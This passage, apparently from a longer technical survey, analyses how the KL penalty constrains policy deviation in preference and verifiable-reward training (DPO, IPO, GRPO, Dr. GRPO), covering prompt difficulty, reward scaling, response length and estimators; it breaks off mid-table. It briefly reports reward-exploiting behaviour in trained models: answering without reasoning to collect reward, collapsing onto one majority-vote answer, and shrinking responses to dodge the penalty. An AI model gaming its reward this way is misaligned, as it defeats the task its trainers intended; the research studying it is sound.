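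A low KL on a prompt with low reward variance is therefore ambiguous. The penalty may be holding the policy near its optimum, or training may not have gotten far. Longer training could help tell the two apart, since KL should level off in the first case and keep rising in the second.

### Unanimous preferences and DPO

The Bradley-Terry formula also determines the gaps in DPO's implicit reward. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers a pair in which everyone prefers the same response. The Bradley-Terry gap is then infinite, and dividing it by beta leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability however high beta is. More generally, the KL penalty restrains the policy less as preferences get closer to unanimous.

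Small samples make this much more common. If 80 percent of people prefer one response, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. With a single label per pair, every preference looks unanimous.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a version for whole datasets. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Every minimum of the DPO loss then has an infinite log ratio between the preferred and the rejected response, for any positive beta. Beta can only slow the approach to this outcome. The loss can reach its minimum without preferred responses becoming more likely, even while the policy moves nearly all its probability to responses that appear nowhere in the data. Separate parameters are a strong assumption, but Fisch and colleagues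 consider it more realistic than it looks, because models have billions of parameters and datasets have few labels per prompt.

One remedy is to keep an explicit reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that, in practice, reward models trained on unanimous labels underfit them and produce finite reward gaps, which protects the policy trained afterward. Fisch and colleagues add this protection to DPO-style training by fitting the policy's log ratios to a trained reward model's gaps. Their method performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data.

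Another reply is to change the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which uses the squared error

`loss = ( h − 1 / (2 · beta) )²`

where h is the shift in the log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Every labeled pair has the same finite target, 5 nats at beta = 0.1. When annotators disagree about a pair, the labels pull in opposite directions and the best shift is `(2p − 1)/(2 · beta)`. The table compares the two methods for a single pair at beta = 0.1.

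| Share preferring the first response | Shift under DPO (nats) | Shift under IPO (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | unbounded | 5.0 |

IPO narrows the differences considerably, but *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that it does so indiscriminately, weakening the signal from clear preferences and strengthening it for close ones. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that limiting the ratio between two responses' probabilities doesn't keep the policy near the reference model. Both responses could become a thousand times less likely while the ratio stayed the same.

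The choice of loss may also matter less than the theory suggests. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) agree that DPO's logistic loss pushes the gap toward infinity and that a squared loss prevents this. But when they compared a family of such losses experimentally, the trade-offs between performance and regularization were similar once they had tuned beta for each loss.

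Real training runs stop long before any gap becomes infinite. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, assumes that training on a pair effectively ends when the gradient of the loss with respect to h, which has size `beta · σ(−beta · h)`, falls below some threshold τ. The shift then stops at

`h = (1/beta) · ln( beta/τ − 1 )`

which is finite even for unanimous labels. It is largest when beta is about 4.6 times τ. Below twice τ, the gradient is too weak from the start and the policy never leaves the reference model. Runs on a 4-billion-parameter model with plain gradient descent had roughly this pattern. KL reached 0.83 nats per token at beta = 0.002 but only 0.54 at beta = 0.01, and at the lowest values of beta the policy stayed close to the reference model.

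*GAW-PO* (2026) also reports that beta matters in practice, but its results differ at low values. DPO's performance peaked at beta = 0.02, dropped sharply below that, and was almost entirely lost at the lowest setting. The choice of optimizer may explain part of the disagreement, since Kruzhilov notes that adaptive optimizers partly hide how the gradient weakens at low beta.

The argument of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore holds for the optimum, but beta still influences how far the policy moves in a finite run. Beta restrains the policy as intended on prompts with conflicting labels, where the optimum is finite. On prompts with unanimous labels, the restraint comes from when training stops and what the network learns on other prompts.

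### Centering and rescaling rewards

Most reinforcement learning recipes adjust rewards before using them. Centering subtracts the mean reward of a prompt's rollouts from each reward. This reduces noise in the gradient but doesn't move the optimum, because every reward for that prompt shifts by the same amount. Dr. GRPO only centers rewards, so differences in scale between prompts remain.

Whole-batch scaling divides all rewards by one number, such as their standard deviation across the batch. This makes runs with different reward models comparable and the average effect of a given beta more predictable. Every prompt gets the same effective coefficient, so differences in scale between prompts remain. That coefficient also depends on which prompts are in the batch.

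Per-prompt scaling divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, s, so that every prompt has the same reward spread. The effective coefficient becomes beta times s, which is higher for prompts with widely spread rewards and lower for prompts whose rewards are nearly equal. The table shows each adjustment applied to the earlier example of two equally common prompts with normally distributed rewards, one narrow (s = 0.5) and one wide (s = 2), at beta = 0.5.

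| Adjustment | What it equalizes | Effective coefficient, narrow / wide | KL in nats, narrow / wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering only | Average reward of each prompt | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 8 |
| Centering and whole-batch scaling | Overall spread of each batch | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.24 / 3.8 |
| Centering and per-prompt scaling | Spread on each prompt | 0.25 / 1 | 2 / 2 |

Both kinds of scaling give an average KL of 2 nats here, but only per-prompt scaling gives every prompt the same KL. These figures assume that the trainer measures each spread under the reference model and divides only the reward by it, leaving the KL penalty unscaled. If the trainer subtracts the penalty from the reward before dividing, the division scales both by the same factor, and that prompt's optimum does not change.

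Per-prompt scaling helps when differences in scale are an artifact of the reward model. But it also discards real information, because it treats a prompt whose responses differ greatly in quality like one whose responses barely differ. Suppose every rollout for a prompt is correct and their rewards differ only through a length reward with a standard deviation of 0.01. Dividing by 0.01 makes every sharpness factor on that prompt a hundred times larger, so small differences in length affect the policy as much as correctness does on other prompts. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, which depends only on the success rate when rewards are 0 or 1.

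## How prompt difficulty changes the deviation

When a program marks each response right or wrong, the reward gap is 1 on every prompt, so the sharpness factor is always 1/beta. The KL at the optimum still varies widely because it also depends on the reference model's success rate on the prompt, p, which is low for hard prompts. Let q be the policy's success rate on the same prompt.

### The optimum when rewards are 0 or 1

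The closed-form optimum multiplies the weight of every correct response by `exp(1/beta)` and leaves the weights of incorrect responses alone. After normalization, the policy's success rate is

`q = p · e^(1/beta) / ( 1 − p + p · e^(1/beta) )`

which amounts to adding 1/beta to the log odds of success. The denominator is Z(x). *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a version of this normalizer for rewards that take any two values, and there the gap between the two values replaces the 1. The paper adds that estimating the normalizer requires the success rate of the particular prompt, since an average over prompts generally estimates something else.

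Because responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, the ratio of policy to reference probability takes only two values, q/p for correct responses and (1 − q)/(1 − p) for incorrect ones, and the KL is

`KL = q · ln( q/p ) + (1 − q) · ln[ (1 − q)/(1 − p) ]`

This is also the minimum KL needed to raise the success rate from p to q.

At the optimum, q is higher than p, so the second term is negative. The first term is at most ln(1/p), so the KL can't exceed ln(1/p), however low beta is. A policy that sampled from the reference model and discarded every failure would have a KL of exactly ln(1/p). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves that the optimum approaches this policy as beta goes to zero, although it still assigns some probability to failures at any positive beta.

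Beta also limits the KL. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference model, so q − beta · KL is at least p, and the KL is at most (q − p)/beta. If beta is so high that the optimal policy succeeds only slightly more often than the reference model, the KL must be small.

### The difficulty at which KL peaks

The table gives the optimum for four success rates and two values of beta.

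| Reference success rate p | Limit ln(1/p), nats | Optimal success rate, beta = 0.1 | KL, beta = 0.1 | Optimal success rate, beta = 0.5 | KL, beta = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | over 0.999 | 0.11 | 0.985 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | over 0.999 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.996 | 4.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.00001 | 11.51 | 0.18 | 1.61 | 0.00007 | 0.00008 |

At beta = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by about 22,000. If the reference model succeeds on a prompt 1% of the time (p = 0.01), the optimal policy almost always succeeds, so the KL is close to its limit. But if the reference model succeeds only once in 100,000 attempts, the optimal policy still succeeds less than a fifth of the time. At beta = 0.5, the multiplier is only 7.4, and the policy already stays close to the reference model at p = 0.01.

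Deviation is therefore largest at an intermediate difficulty. Setting the derivative of the KL with respect to p to zero puts the peak where

`Z(x) = 1 / [ beta · (1 − e^(−1/beta)) ]`

At beta = 0.5, the KL peaks at 0.47 nats, where p = 0.21. At beta = 0.1, it peaks at 6.7 nats, where p = 0.0004. As beta becomes very large, the peak approaches p = 0.5, where the variance of a 0-or-1 reward is greatest.

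At the low coefficients common in reasoning training, KL peaks on prompts too hard for training to learn from. With an undivided reward and beta = 0.04, the value used in the DeepSeekMath run, the peak would be at a success rate of about one in three billion. On every prompt that the reference model ever solves in practice, the optimal policy almost always succeeds and its KL is about ln(1/p), so harder prompts have more KL.

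If p is exactly 0 or 1, every response the reference model can give earns the same reward, so the optimal policy is the reference model, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves.

The same paper also covers a pass@k reward, which counts a prompt as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A policy with success rate q has an expected reward of 1 − (1 − q)^k, which rises more slowly as q increases. The effective coefficient at the optimum is beta divided by the slope of this reward with respect to q, `k · (1 − q)^(k−1)`. For k = 8, it is 16 times beta if q is 0.5, but less than a seventh of beta if q is 0.01. For k = 1, it is beta on every prompt.

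### How GRPO's division changes the effective coefficient

For 0-or-1 rewards, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by is √(p(1 − p)). Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the consequences. In the first round of training the policy is still the reference model, so a correct response has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and an incorrect one has −√(p/(1 − p)). The gap between them is 1/√(p(1 − p)) instead of 1, so the effective coefficient is

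`beta_eff = beta · √( p(1 − p) )`

The effective KL coefficient is never more than half of beta, and it falls toward zero on very easy and very hard prompts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, calls the extra weight on these prompts a "question-level difficulty bias".

The next table compares the first-round optimum at beta = 0.5 with and without the division.

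| p | Effective coefficient with division | Log-odds shift with division | KL with division | Log-odds shift without | KL without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 6.7 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 20.1 | 4.61 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0016 | 632 | 11.5 | 2 | 0.00008 |

The division matters most on hard prompts. At p = 0.01, it raises the policy's KL from the reference model nearly sixtyfold, from less than a tenth of a nat, and the resulting policy almost always succeeds. The shift grows roughly as 1/√p, much faster than the ln(1/p) nats needed to overcome the low starting odds, so the KL no longer shrinks on the hardest prompts. These results assume that the trainer knows each prompt's success rate exactly.

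Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, conclude instead that the division makes prompts more equal. They rely on the small-gap approximation, in which KL is the reward variance divided by 2 · beta². Divided rewards have a variance of 1, so this gives 1/(2 · beta²) on every prompt. They measure KL in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, but the two directions agree at this level of approximation. However, the reward gaps are rarely small compared with beta. At beta = 0.5 the approximation gives 2 nats, but a prompt with p = 0.5 can't have more than 0.69. At the coefficients trainers use, the KL at the optimum is close to ln(1/p) on most prompts, so it is far from equal across them.

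### The success rate from one round to the next

As training changes the success rate, it also changes the standard deviation and with it the effective coefficient. Mroueh models this as a sequence of rounds. Each round computes advantages from the previous policy's success rate and then finds the policy that maximizes the resulting objective exactly, always with the original reference model in the penalty. If `q_n` is the success rate after round n, then

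`ln[ q_n/(1 − q_n) ] = ln[ p/(1 − p) ] + 1 / ( beta · √( q_{n−1}(1 − q_{n−1}) + ε ) )`

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

With p = 0.5 and beta = 2, a high value that makes the steps visible, the success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.731, 0.755, 0.762 and 0.764 over successive rounds, and settles at 0.765. Without division by the reward's standard deviation, the optimum would be 0.62. At beta = 0.5, the same prompt reaches 0.98 after one round and is practically at 1 after two, while the optimum without the division would be 0.88.

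A fixed point is a value that the recursion maps to itself, like 0.765 here. Mroueh proves that if the reference model's success rate is strictly between 0 and 1, every fixed point lies above it. There can be more than one fixed point, and one of them is nearly always almost 1.

The recursion does not always converge. With p = 0.001 and beta = 5, the success rate jumps to 0.35 in the first round because the tiny standard deviation makes the effective coefficient very low. The higher success rate increases the standard deviation and therefore the effective coefficient, so the optimum falls to 0.0015 in the second round, then rises to 0.14 in the third. Mroueh derives a prompt-dependent lower limit on beta above which the recursion converges if it starts close enough to the fixed point.

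These swings come from optimizing each round fully. Following earlier work, Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when groups are large and steps are small, GRPO maximizes 2 · arcsin(√q) for each prompt instead of q. The slope of this curve is 1/√(q(1 − q)), the same factor as in the recursion. Subtracting beta times KL from the curve and setting the derivative to zero gives the fixed-point equation, apart from ε. Small gradient steps from p = 0.001 at beta = 5 would therefore raise the success rate to the fixed point, about 0.009, and stop there.

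The recursion also leaves out clipping and assumes that the network can represent any policy. Mroueh relaxes the second assumption and shows that the success rate still ends near the fixed point if the total error across rounds is small.

To test the theory, Mroueh trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems for one epoch, with beta = 0.1 and 16 rollouts per problem. The average success rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 21 to 37.5 percent. On individual problems, the success rate quickly reached 1, oscillated, or barely moved when the reference model had never succeeded. These patterns fit the theory, but at beta = 0.1 the log-odds shift is about 20 nats or more in nearly every case, so the recursion predicts near-certain success on any problem that the reference model solves even once in a million attempts. The average of 37.5 percent suggests that one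 epoch left the policy well short of most fixed points. The result also depends on how well training transferred to the test problems, which were not in the training set.

### Groups with no reward signal

If all of a prompt's rollouts succeed or all of them fail, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. With G independent rollouts and a current success rate q, this happens with probability

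`q^G + (1 − q)^G`

If each rollout succeeds with probability q, the chance that eight rollouts all succeed or all fail is under 1 percent at q = 0.5, 43 percent at q = 0.9 and 92 percent at q = 0.01.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with success rates measured from 64 rollouts of an 8-billion-parameter model. They found that 44 percent of groups would have no reward signal with eight rollouts per group, and 17 percent would still have none with 64. The model had solved 7.2 percent of the problems in every rollout and 4.0 percent in none, and at those measured rates no group size would produce a signal for these problems.

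In such a group, the KL term is the only part of the loss that can change the policy. Its gradient is zero at the start of training, because the policy still equals the reference model. Once updates on other prompts have moved the policy on this prompt, the KL term pulls it back toward the reference. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on 190 mathematics problems, each of which the model had either solved in all of 512 rollouts or failed in all of them. The advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the updates.

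*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the per-token gradient of GRPO's usual KL estimate, which is asymmetric. If the policy has made a sampled token less likely than it was under the reference model, the upward push is beta times (u − 1), where u is the ratio of reference to policy probability, and this can grow without limit. If the policy has made the token more likely, the downward push is at most beta. With the small values of beta now in use, the KL term therefore does little in any one step to undo an increase in a token's probability.

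Small groups also weaken the effect of GRPO's division. In a group of eight that contains both outcomes, the measured success rate can't be below 1/8, even if the true rate is one in a million. Jia and colleagues list the sharpness factor for each possible number of correct answers, which ranges only from 2/beta for an even split to about 3/beta for one or seven correct. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that when the true success rate is below 1/G, the measured rate is too high in every group with mixed outcomes, so the advantages are too low.

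Averaged over all groups, including those with no signal, the advantage gap on a very hard prompt is about √(G − 1), rather than the large-group value of 1/√p. With eight rollouts, the gap is about 2.6, so the effective coefficient can't fall much below 0.38 · beta. At beta = 0.5 and p = 0.01, this reduces the first-round log-odds shift from 20.1 to 5.2 and the KL from 4.6 nats to 2.4. At p = 0.00001, the KL drops from 11.5 nats to below 0.01. With groups of this size, the KL is once again highest at an intermediate difficulty. The large-group formula needs many more rollouts to be accurate on hard prompts than on balanced ones. Bay and Yearick calculate that the average update comes within 5 percent of its large-group value with 11 rollouts at a success rate of 0.5, but needs 69 at a success rate of 0.05.

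DAPO discards groups with no reward signal and samples new prompts in their place. In a run with a KL penalty, the discarded groups also contribute no KL gradient.

Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before the division creates a different problem. If every rollout in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by their penalties, and the division magnifies these differences as it does small length rewards. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that this placement distorts what GRPO maximizes, by an amount that depends on how KL varies on each prompt, and reports that training collapsed in its experiments.

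### Removing the division

Dr. GRPO skips the division, so the effective coefficient is beta on every prompt and the optimum is the one in the first table. At a high beta, the policy therefore deviates much less on hard prompts than it would with the division. At beta = 0.001, skipping the division changes the optimum very little, because a shift of 1,000 nats is already enough to bring the deviation on any solvable prompt close to ln(1/p). The division still affects the path of training at such a low beta.

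Bay and Yearick estimated the share of the gradient on Big-Math that goes to problems with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9. With very large groups, the share is 24.7 percent under GRPO and 13.9 percent under Dr. GRPO. With groups of eight, the shares are 17.0 and 14.3 percent. They also simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a separate one-parameter policy and a starting success rate drawn from the Big-Math distribution. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts had an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Part of this gap may reflect speed, since GRPO divides by a standard deviation that never exceeds 0.5, which at least doubles each update. The simulation had no KL penalty and no parameters shared between prompts, so it shows how the division redirects the reward signal but not how KL responds.

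The original Dr. GRPO experiments, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, can't settle that either, because they used a beta of 0 throughout. The method also dropped GRPO's division by response length, and the main benefit the paper reports is shorter incorrect responses.

### Training runs sorted by difficulty

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on one problem at a time, using eight rollouts per step and a default beta of 0.001. It classed a problem as easy if all eight initial rollouts succeeded, hard if none did and medium otherwise, and tracked reward and KL on one example of each. The policy reached a high reward on all three, but KL grew much more on the hard one.

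The derivation predicts a larger KL on harder problems, because no policy can solve a hard problem reliably at a low KL. Raising the success rate from 0.01 to near certainty requires a KL of at least 4.6 nats, compared with 0.1 nats when starting from 0.9. At beta = 0.001, the penalty for 4.6 nats is less than 0.005, which is negligible next to a reward of 1. But the comparison covers only three examples and doesn't show how far each policy's KL exceeded the minimum.

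Some of the movement on hard problems was harmful. On one geometry problem, the model earned its reward by stating the correct answer with no reasoning. Training on this problem alone cut the average response from 511 tokens to 46 within 58 steps, and accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 65.0 to 48.4 percent. A rare success is more likely than a common one to be a lucky guess or a shortcut. This means the optimum moves furthest on hard prompts, where the reward is less reliable.

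Zhou and colleagues compared five difficulty levels within a single GRPO run on the MATH dataset. Easy questions had large gradients at first, then stopped contributing as the model solved them consistently. Hard questions improved slowly and many errors remained, because the model could not learn from a question until one of its rollouts succeeded. For a low success rate q, the chance of at least one success among G rollouts is about G · q, and in practice it is lower because rollouts for the same question tend to fail in similar ways.

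Experiments have produced conflicting results about which problems are best for training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports the best results from medium problems and the worst from hard ones. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, found that hard problems worked best when they trained several models on different tenths of a dataset. On grade-school mathematics, training on the hardest tenth raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 34 percentage points, while training on the easiest tenth raised it by only 3.5.

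Different definitions of "hard" probably explain most of the conflict. Pikus and colleagues chose the hardest tenth of a fairly easy dataset, on which the models still succeeded often enough to learn. In the 4-billion-parameter run on that tenth, 34 percent of training steps had a group with both correct and incorrect rollouts, compared with under 4 percent on the easiest tenth. Across their models and subsets, this share accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in improvement (R² = 0.66). More than 96 percent of steps on the easiest tenth therefore gave no reward signal, so any KL penalty was the only thing acting on the policy in those steps.

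## How response length and token position change the deviation

Two prompts can have the same reward scale and the same success rate and still differ in KL, because one needs a one-line answer and the other needs pages of reasoning. The log probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the log ratio of policy to reference is also a sum over tokens. Averaging it over the policy's own responses gives the chain rule for KL:

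`KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y~π} Σ_t KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y_<t) )`

Here `y_<t` is the part of the response before token t. Each term compares the two models' next-token probabilities given the same `y_<t`, which the policy generates. No term can be negative, so extra tokens can't lower a response's total.

### Why long responses cost more

A divergence of 0.01 nats on one token is small. If the reference model is evenly split between two words, a policy that picks one of them 57 percent of the time diverges by about that much. Over 100 tokens, 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat, and over 10,000 tokens it adds up to 100 nats. At beta = 0.04, the penalty is 0.04 for the short response and 4 for the long one. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 in both cases, so the penalty on the long response is larger than the most reward it could earn.

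When rewards are 0 or 1, the optimal policy's KL from the reference model is at most ln(1/p) regardless of response length, where p is the reference model's success rate. At a success rate of 1 percent, the limit is 4.6 nats. That allows an average of 0.046 nats per token over 100 tokens, but only 0.00046 over 10,000. For the longer responses, the policy has to leave most token probabilities almost unchanged and change those of the few tokens that decide whether the answer is right.

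Training rarely changes a network's behavior at only a few tokens. A habit such as writing shorter sentences or checking each step affects tokens throughout a response, so its total KL grows with response length even if its effect on the reward doesn't.

### Summing and averaging over tokens

PPO subtracts beta times the log ratio at every token, so the penalty on a response is a sum. GRPO's loss averages over the tokens of each response instead. Without clipping and the ratio of new to old probabilities, a response with |y| tokens contributes

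`(1/|y|) · Σ_t [ advantage − beta · KL_t ]`

where `KL_t` is an estimate of the divergence at token t. The table compares the penalties at beta = 0.04.

| Response length | Total KL at 0.01 nats per token | Penalty if summed | Penalty if averaged | Averaged penalty for 1 nat in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.0004 | 0.00004 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4 | 0.0004 | 0.000004 |

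Summing the KL divergence over tokens penalizes long responses more, because they accumulate more divergence. Averaging it gives responses with the same divergence per token the same penalty, regardless of length. If two responses have the same total divergence, averaging penalizes the shorter one more.

GRPO divides the advantage and the KL penalty by the same response length, so the balance between them at each token within a response doesn't depend on length, even though the averaged penalties look negligible next to a reward of 1. The division matters when responses of different lengths update the same parameters. Each token in a 100-token rollout has 100 times the weight of a token in a 10,000-token rollout, so short responses influence the update disproportionately, through both the reward and the KL term. Dr. GRPO drops the division, which gives every token equal weight and long responses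 more total influence.

### Whether a token pays for later divergence

An early token also determines what the policy writes next. A response that opens with one method of proof may stay close to the reference model, while one that opens with another may diverge for pages. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, compare two gradients that treat this differently. Let `ρ_t` be the log ratio at token t, `g_t` the gradient of that token's log probability, and L the length of the response. The gradients of the penalty are

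`sequence level:  E Σ_t ( ρ_t + ρ_{t+1} + … + ρ_L ) · g_t`

`token level:  E Σ_t ρ_t · g_t`

The sequence-level version is the true gradient of the per-prompt KL. It penalizes each token for its own log ratio and those of all later tokens. The token-level version treats the preceding tokens as fixed and penalizes each token only for its own log ratio.

Suppose a theorem can be proved by two methods, and the policy and the reference model each choose the first half the time. The policy diverges from the reference model by 10 nats after choosing the first method and matches it exactly after choosing the second. The log ratio of the choice itself is zero, so the token-level penalty doesn't affect the choice. At beta = 0.1, the sequence-level penalty is 1 higher for the first method than for the second, so the policy will move away from the first method unless its reward is at least 1 higher.

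PPO with the penalty in the reward follows the sequence-level gradient, while GRPO's loss has only the token-level form. Researchers disagree about which works better. Zhang and Ba recommend the token-level gradient for reasoning and tool use, where responses are long and rewards are reliable. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine and tested it on seven datasets. GRPO averaged 31.2 percent with a fixed reference model and 34.8 percent when the reference was a moving average of the policy's past weights, as in Zhang and Ba's own method. WARP, an earlier method that also uses a moving average but has a sequence-level penalty, averaged 10.6 percent. WARP is a separate algorithm, so the type of gradient may not account for the whole gap.

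*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* argues, in contrast, that GRPO should penalize tokens for later divergence. Its method computes the advantage from the reward alone, then reduces each token's advantage by beta times the sum of the log ratios for that token and all later ones. The paper reports that, in its main large-model setting, this method solves more mathematics problems within 16 attempts than putting the penalty in the loss, with higher entropy and less drift from the reference model.

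Shah and colleagues found that putting the penalty in the reward worked better, which also favors the sequence-level gradient. For Qwen2.5-7B at beta = 0.05, the average relative gains were 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, they were 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on science. However, the two versions also used different KL estimators, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalizing tokens for later divergence either.

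Response length may explain part of the disagreement, since Shah and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens in these runs. Summing log ratios over more later tokens adds noise. When two distributions are close, the variance of the log ratio is about twice the KL, so at 0.01 nats per token each log ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the tokens are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of 1.4 nats over 100 tokens and 14 nats over 10,000. At beta = 0.04, one standard deviation changes the penalty on the first token by about 0.06 in the short response and 0.57 in the long one, which is more than half the reward for a correct answer. The sequence-level gradient is correct on average at any length, but on long responses it may need far more rollouts to be useful.

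### Reasoning, decisions and final answers

If the KL penalty is summed over tokens, a policy can change a short part of its response with little penalty. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, apply this to models that check their own work. They divide a response into attempts, which contain reasoning and a candidate answer, and decisions to stop or try again. The penalty on an attempt is summed over all its tokens, while the penalty on a decision doesn't grow with length. If both diverge equally per token, a 500-token attempt carries about 500 times the penalty of a one-token decision. The reward has no such imbalance because both receive the same advantage. Zhao and colleagues prove that the ratio of the penalties grows with the length of the attempt, and conclude that KL regularization constrains reasoning heavily while leaving decisions relatively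 free.

The proof compares only immediate penalties. In the recursion that Zhao and colleagues derive, retrying also incurs the expected penalty on the next attempt. A decision to stop does incur little penalty, but a decision to retry can lead to hundreds more tokens of divergence. The proof also assumes that the trainer includes the summed penalty in the reward. Zhao and colleagues say that both PPO and GRPO do this, but the standard GRPO loss penalizes each token only for its own divergence. Under that loss, a decision token and a reasoning token with the same log ratio are pulled equally toward the reference model.

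The experiments compare reinforcement learning with supervised training, not different KL penalties, so they don't test the claim about KL. After training on multiplication problems, the model trained by reinforcement learning still rejected 40 to 60 percent of its wrong answers on much harder problems. The model trained on written examples of self-correction rejected almost none. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mainly improves decisions, but it doesn't show that an uneven KL penalty is the reason.

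*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about final answers. It studies training without answer keys, in which a rollout earns a reward if its final answer matches the majority answer in its group. The policy can raise this reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. Changing only the answer adds KL on far fewer tokens than changing the reasoning does. The paper shows that if a policy diverges by at least a fixed amount on a constant fraction of its reasoning tokens, the total KL grows at least linearly with the length of the reasoning.

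Suppose the reference model gives a particular final answer with probability 1 in 1,000 after any line of reasoning, and the policy learns to give it every time without changing its reasoning. The KL is about 6.9 nats, however long the reasoning is. If the probability varies with the reasoning but still averages 1 in 1,000, the KL is higher. By comparison, a KL of 0.01 nats per token over 3,000 tokens of reasoning would add up to 30 nats. Averaging over tokens wouldn't change the comparison, because it divides both totals by the same length.

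In the experiments, models trained by majority vote did converge on one final answer across whole batches, and their accuracy fell sharply. Ye and colleagues then removed the reward and KL gradients from the answer tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B, their full method averaged 43.3 percent over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4 for the best majority-vote checkpoint and 43.9 for training with real answer keys. The method also replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a graded reward, so the masking may not explain all of the improvement over majority vote.

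The KL penalty probably played a small part in the collapse itself. These runs used beta = 0.005, which gives a penalty of 0.035 for 6.9 nats and 0.15 for 30 nats, both small next to a reward of 1. The voting reward directly favors repeating one answer, and the penalty was too weak to prevent that.

### Responses that shrink

A summed penalty in the reward also favors short responses. At 0.01 nats per token, a 10,000-token rollout accumulates 50 nats more than a 5,000-token rollout. At beta = 0.04, this difference lowers the reward by 2, twice the reward for a correct answer. A policy could avoid most of this penalty by ending its responses earlier. GRPO's loss doesn't create this incentive directly, because a token that ends the response gets no credit for the later divergence it prevents.

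In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) trained chat models using PPO, with a reference model made by averaging the weights of two separately fine-tuned models. With high KL coefficients, response length tended toward zero. They called this the "KL-Hack" because an empty response has no KL. They settled on a coefficient of 0.01 for their method, compared with 0.2 for ordinary PPO, and left the problem to future research.

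The choice of reference may have made the problem worse. The reference was the average of the two fine-tuned models, but the policy started as one of them, so it already diverged from the reference on every token. Writing fewer tokens was a quick way to reduce the total KL. In ordinary training, the policy starts with zero KL even at full length.

The exact objective does not favor empty responses. A policy identical to the reference model has zero KL at any response length. If the policy always stops immediately and the reference model does so once in a million responses, the KL is 13.8 nats, because the token that ends a response has a log ratio too. An empty response has no penalty only if the code leaves that token out of the sum. The shrinking is therefore better evidence of a problem in how training optimizes the penalty than of a flaw in KL itself.

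### Estimating KL from one token

Computing the exact KL at a token requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which Zhang and Ba put at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens for modern models. Most trainers use only the token that the policy actually sampled. Let u be the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. The three common estimators, which John Schulman described in 2020, are

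`k1 = −ln u      k2 = (ln u)² / 2      k3 = u − 1 − ln u`

If the policy has doubled a token's probability, u is 0.5, and k1, k2 and k3 are 0.69, 0.24 and 0.19. If the policy has halved it, they are −0.69, 0.24 and 0.31. The average of k1 over tokens sampled from the policy is the KL, but individual values are often negative and vary widely. k2 is never negative, but its average generally differs from the KL. GRPO uses k3 because it is never negative and its average is the KL. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) caution in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that the variance of k3 can be infinite when the two distributions differ greatly.

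An estimator can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient. When a trainer puts the estimator in the loss, the software differentiates the formula for the sampled token but can't differentiate the sampling. The resulting gradient is a number times the gradient of the token's log probability. For the token-level KL, that number should be the log ratio, `ln(π/π_ref)`. When the number is positive, the penalty lowers the token's probability. The table shows the number each estimator gives.

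| Policy probability ÷ reference probability | Correct value, also given by k2 | k3 | k1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 1 |
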